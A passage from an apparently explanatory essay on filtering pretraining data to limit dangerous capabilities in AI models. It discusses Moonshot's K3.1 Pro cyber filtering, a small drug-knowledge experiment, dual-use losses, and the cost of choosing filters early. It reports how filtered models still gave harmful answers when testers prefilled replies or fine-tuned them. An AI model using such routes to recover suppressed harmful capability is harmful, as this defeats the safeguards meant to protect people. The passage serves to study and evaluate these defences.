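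One explanation is that exploiting a flaw draws on abilities that any good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code, forming a hypothesis about what it does and testing it. Training on ordinary programming would then improve hacking too. Alternatively, the filter may have missed much of the security material, since bug reports and fixes are common in programming data. The published scores are consistent with either explanation, and both may be true.

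The case also does not test filtering throughout pretraining, because Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. It therefore started with whatever K3 had already learned about security, and the cuts affected only later training. Filtering from the beginning might have lowered the score further. The comparison also provides no evidence about tamper resistance, because it does not measure how much extra training would regain the missing 9.5 points.

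Moonshot's goal, as Baptista quotes it, was to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model harmless. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That standard limits how much the release adds to what people can already do, but it lets open models keep getting more capable as closed models improve.

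A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows how a harmful ability can develop even when the filter removes everything it is meant to. They trained 135-million-parameter models on text about invented drugs and their effects. The models had to say what a drug does and which drug produces a given effect, but refuse the second kind of question when the effect was harmful. Filtering removed all text that went from a harmful effect back to its cause, but kept warnings about side effects, which a patient might need.

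The filtered model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when testers wrote the start of its replies, and 43.2% of the time after more training on harmless data. It had evidently learned from the safe examples how to reverse the relation between a drug and its effect, and could apply this to the side effects described in its training data. Removing the warnings as well brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.46% to 53.89%.

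### Lost uses and the cost of choosing early

That drop illustrates a wider objection to filtering, which is that knowledge needed for harm often has other uses. Glarou and Jaggi's method made medical knowledge as a whole harder to acquire. Their experiment needed a large, well-defined subject, but few hospitals or researchers would want a model with that gap. In security, Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. Removing a model's ability to recognise flaws would also prevent it from helping to repair them.

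Better filters can reduce these losses. The crude word list in *Deep Ignorance* discarded nearly twice as many documents in the final phase as the version with a classifier, and filtering individual tokens should lose even less. But no classifier can separate harmful from useful knowledge when the same fact serves both purposes. The protein paper mentions an alternative to filtering that can produce two models, one with the sensitive capability for trusted users and one without it. This would preserve the scientific uses only for people the developer has approved, which gives up part of the value of open weights.

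Filtering adds a modest amount of computation for a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway. In *Deep Ignorance*, the whole process took about a day and a half on 80 processors. A bigger problem is that the developer has to decide what to remove before knowing what the model will be able to do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers have not established which training content leads to which capabilities. If a filter misses something important, correcting the mistake properly means pretraining again. Deeb and Roger considered this impractical and gave it as a reason to study unlearning.
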